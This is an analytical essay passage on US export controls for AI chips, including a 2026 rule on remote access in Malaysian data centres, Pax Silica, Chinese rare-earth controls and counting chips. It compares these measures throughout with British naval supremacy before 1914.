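Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, above all in Johor, in southern Malaysia. On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule against this. The rule, which took effect four days later, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a newsletter article that supports the rule, puts the limit at roughly 760 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.

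Suppose a data centre in Johor lawfully bought its chips in 2024 to serve European customers and now wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a company in Beijing. The chips would stay in Johor, but the rule treats the change of use as a transfer that needs American permission. This resembles the doctrine of continuous voyage, which northern courts applied to British cargoes in the American Civil War.

The legal basis for restricting remote access to AI chips is uncertain. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that officials had advised that export rules did not cover renting computing power. Officials had also supported a bill to give them authority over it, but Congress has not passed it.

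The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American and the supplier files monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

### Pax Silica and rare earths

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and depend less on China. The name recalls the Pax Britannica. IANS's *AI security* (2026) counted 24 members in June 2026, and Paraguay joined in October, according to ABC Color's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica, la alianza de EE.UU* (2026).

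On 15 November the United States and nine other participants signed a declaration in San Francisco that calls for cooperation in protecting sensitive technologies and sets up working groups (reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed, although ASML and TSMC are the hardest companies in the supply chain to replace. Singapore signed on the day that Washington announced the new licence requirement for its chips, but signing did not exempt it.

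China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and electronics. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 per cent, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025 exporters have needed licences for seven of these metals. In October 2025 China announced broader controls that also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover chips made in Taiwan.

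Trump and President Xi Jinping then agreed a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. China has since extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, as Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports. It has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). China still requires licences to export the seven metals.

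### Watching and cutting off

The political scientists Farrell and Newman set out the best-known theory of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that large networks tend to develop hubs, a few points with far more connections than the rest, whereas many liberal writers had expected economic networks to spread power among countries and make them depend on one another. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what others send through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard could see every cell. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

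A government also needs suitable laws and institutions to use a hub. In international bank messaging, the United States and its allies could, if they agreed, demand information and exclude a country's banks. On the internet, the United States could demand information from American companies without its allies' consent, but it had no legal means of making those companies cut a country off.

Chip controls began mainly as a chokepoint. The November 2026 rule adds some of the panopticon effect, because it requires data centres to identify their customers and requires suppliers to report the quantity and destination of many chips each month. Britain similarly used shipping papers and telegrams in the First World War to learn where neutral cargoes were going.

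Chips fit the theory less well than bank messages do. A bank needs the messaging network for every payment, but a chip keeps working for years after it is sold, so an export ban only stops its owner from buying more. Rented computing is closer to the insurance and credit that London supplied before 1914, because the provider can withdraw it at any time. If the United States drove Chinese companies out of foreign data centres, it would slow them down now but lose the ability to cut them off later.

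The article also cites Nicholas Lambert's account of British plans for economic warfare, so this part of the comparison with Britain is not new. IAPS compares compute with oil and steel. Neither source compares chip controls with the Royal Navy in detail, and the comparisons that follow do not come from them.

### The cost of catching up

France, Russia, Germany and the United States all built first-class battleships, though none had a fleet to match Britain's. China has never received an EUV machine. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Dutch government had licensed ASML to sell it one in 2018 but, after American pressure, had let the licence lapse. According to press reports, Chinese engineers had a prototype by 2025, but it had not yet made a working chip. In Koyama and colleagues' model of sea power, the fixed cost of entry keeps weaker states out. That cost therefore looks higher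 for chips than it was for battleships.

A country can have good AI without making the best chips, because it can rent chips, smuggle them or use fewer of them. In late 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 matched the performance of GPT-4, an American model from 2023, at about a tenth of the training cost, partly because it used more efficient methods. France had similarly found a cheap way to compete with Britain when it built the *Gloire*. IAPS adds that efficient methods also help companies with more chips train larger models.

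ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supply about a fifth of China's compute and a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s. In its model, every tenth of this rented compute that the new rule stops would set back the growth of China's advanced compute by a little over a month as of the end of 2028, so stopping half would gain the United States five to six months. ChinaTalk describes its numbers as illustrative, and they measure chips rather than the quality of AI systems. Even so, a delay of months is much shorter than the nearly two years by which Britain's *Royal Oak* beat its French rivals.

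Britain also sold its technology, including battleships to Japan, much as Nvidia sold H200s to China. But Japan was Britain's ally by 1902, while China is the main rival of the United States.

### What a rival has to fear

Other great powers tolerated the British fleet partly because it could not occupy their territory. Export controls can't do that either, and China still has its own army, factories and chip designers. In this respect, Levy and Thompson's explanation of why leading navies faced few hostile coalitions could also apply to chips.

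The comparison is weaker if AI itself becomes a decisive military advantage. In 1890 everyone knew roughly what a British battleship could do to other navies and coastal towns, but nobody knows what a much more capable AI system could do to another country's defences. A Chinese government that expected such a system within a few years could see chip controls as a threat to its survival.

The chip supply chain is also more exposed to attack than Britain's dockyards were. Those were at home, behind the strongest fleet in the world, whereas most of TSMC's leading-edge factories are in Taiwan, which China claims and which lies about 130 kilometres from the mainland at the nearest point. A war there could deprive both the United States and China of new chips.

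### Rewards and promises

A safe sea lane was a public good, so Britain could not reserve it for friendly countries. A chip is more like an Admiralty chart, which the owner can sell to some buyers and refuse to others. The United States can therefore use chips to reward cooperation, which Britain could not do with safe sea lanes. But China has less reason to value American control than Germany had to value British patrols, which also protected German merchant ships.

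The United States has also promised less than Britain did. Britain accepted limits on its rights at sea in the Declaration of Paris, and no government withdrew from it before 1914. The United States has signed no comparable treaty on chips. Officials consider applications under the new rule case by case and, according to ChinaTalk, have not said what factors they will weigh. American policy has changed direction repeatedly. The government introduced worldwide licences in January 2025, allowed the sale of H200s a year later and imposed new restrictions that November.

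China's commerce ministry said that the latest rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, and threatened countermeasures, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China has an interest in saying so, but a foreign company planning a data centre for the next ten years would also struggle to predict what American rules will allow.

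Allies limit American control of AI chips more reliably than American promises do. If the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments refused to cooperate, China could buy many of the machines and parts it needs. The United States could threaten their companies with the foreign direct product rule, but frequent threats would give those companies a reason to stop using American technology. Britain faced a similar limit in 1914 and 1915, when it wanted to control neutral trade without pushing neutral countries towards Germany.

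### The cost to the user

British merchants and bankers opposed economic warfare in 1914 because it cost them business. Nvidia could also lose business because of chip controls. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that it would lose nothing overall, because it already had more orders than it could fill. If Nvidia is right, chip controls cost it little while chips are scarce, but would cost it more if demand weakened.

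Chinese limits on rare earths are probably a greater danger to the United States than lost sales. American manufacturers need Chinese metals now, and the truce of 2025 suggests that Chinese pressure worked. But restricting exports would also hurt China. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks China should hold off because new controls would destroy the truce. Britain had no equivalent dependence on Germany in 1914, though it relied on American supplies.

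American companies also influence how the government uses the controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for selling more to China. He stepped down in November 2026 amid a scandal that included suspicions that chips had been diverted to China. The board reinstated him later that month after Trump intervened. In WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026), Trump says that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do". Congressional investigations continue.

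The administration is divided. BIS describes the rule on rented chips as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the Commerce Department has to enforce it. In 1914 the Admiralty and the Board of Trade also disagreed over how far to restrict British business. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule strictly, and worries about an exemption for data centres that only recommend products or videos. The operator of the two largest Johor sites earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a short-video company, probably TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

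### Counting chips

In 1893 anyone could buy Brassey's Naval Annual and count the world's battleships. AI chips are much harder to count. In 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected about four times as many. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024. American authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of chips from Nvidia, diverted chips to China.

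In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips supplied more than a third of China's compute. By November its estimate was about a fifth. The fall is probably due more to its new model than to any real change, because the overseas sites were growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks large data centres, which are easier to find than chips. ChinaTalk used Epoch's data to count the sites in Johor and nearby Batam with likely Chinese tenants, and found that they added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s between January and October.

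Even an accurate count of chips would not show who had the best AI. The United States had about five times China's AI supercomputing capacity in 2025, but Epoch estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between open models, which anyone can download, and the best closed ones at four to eight months. These gaps are small partly because developers can copy a better model by training a cheaper one on its answers. A shipyard that copied a battleship still had to buy the steel to build it.

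Estimates of China's supply of AI chips often come from people with an interest in the answer, as estimates of German shipbuilding did in the naval scare of 1909. Nvidia can argue for more exports by stressing how fast Huawei is improving. Supporters of controls can cite smuggling to argue for stricter rules, and Huawei's low output to argue that the rules work.

### What to do with a lead

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that well-enforced chip controls could decide whether the United States alone or both the United States and China had the most powerful AI. He thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one if AI systems helped to build better AI systems. IAPS argues more modestly that compute is worth controlling because it is scarce, concentrated and possible to control. Neither argument relies on British history. Britain's lead in any one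 type of warship rarely lasted long, but this is a poor test of Amodei's argument because warships could not help to design better warships.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one country came close to dominating AI, its rivals would stop it by sabotage, ranging from cyberattacks on its AI projects to strikes on its data centres. The paper bases this on nuclear deterrence, but still supports chip controls to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. The nearest British parallel is Germany's fear of an attack like the one on Copenhagen in 1807, when Britain seized the Danish fleet, though in the German case the challenger feared the leader. Britain never attacked the German fleet in peacetime, which shows that a state can watch a dangerous rival grow for years without striking. But battleships took years to build and Britain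 could always order more, so it had less reason to hurry than a country that expected its rival to gain a permanent lead.

Other critics expect controls to produce a rival supply chain. Huang has argued that keeping American companies out of China helps Chinese chipmakers, and John Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution, argued that Chinese companies had learned to use chips efficiently because they were scarce. IAPS replies that if having fewer chips were an advantage, companies would be selling theirs. The H200 episode weakens Huang's case, because China restricted American chips when they were available to it. Chinese companies were keener than their government to buy them. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in South-East Asia, but American officials returned the applications without a decision.

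The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that a monopoly on the best technology matters most. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, which takes decades and many ordinary engineers. His British example is the Industrial Revolution rather than the navy. In his account, Britain pulled ahead because it had many mechanics who could put iron machinery to use, and the United States later overtook it by spreading machine tools widely, although Germany led in chemistry.

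If Ding is right, the United States should probably worry less about a Chinese model that catches up in seven months and more about whether American hospitals, factories and offices use AI well. Chip controls could still matter. As ChinaTalk points out, a company that has copied or stolen a model still needs chips to run it for large numbers of users, so a shortage could slow the spread of AI through the Chinese economy too.
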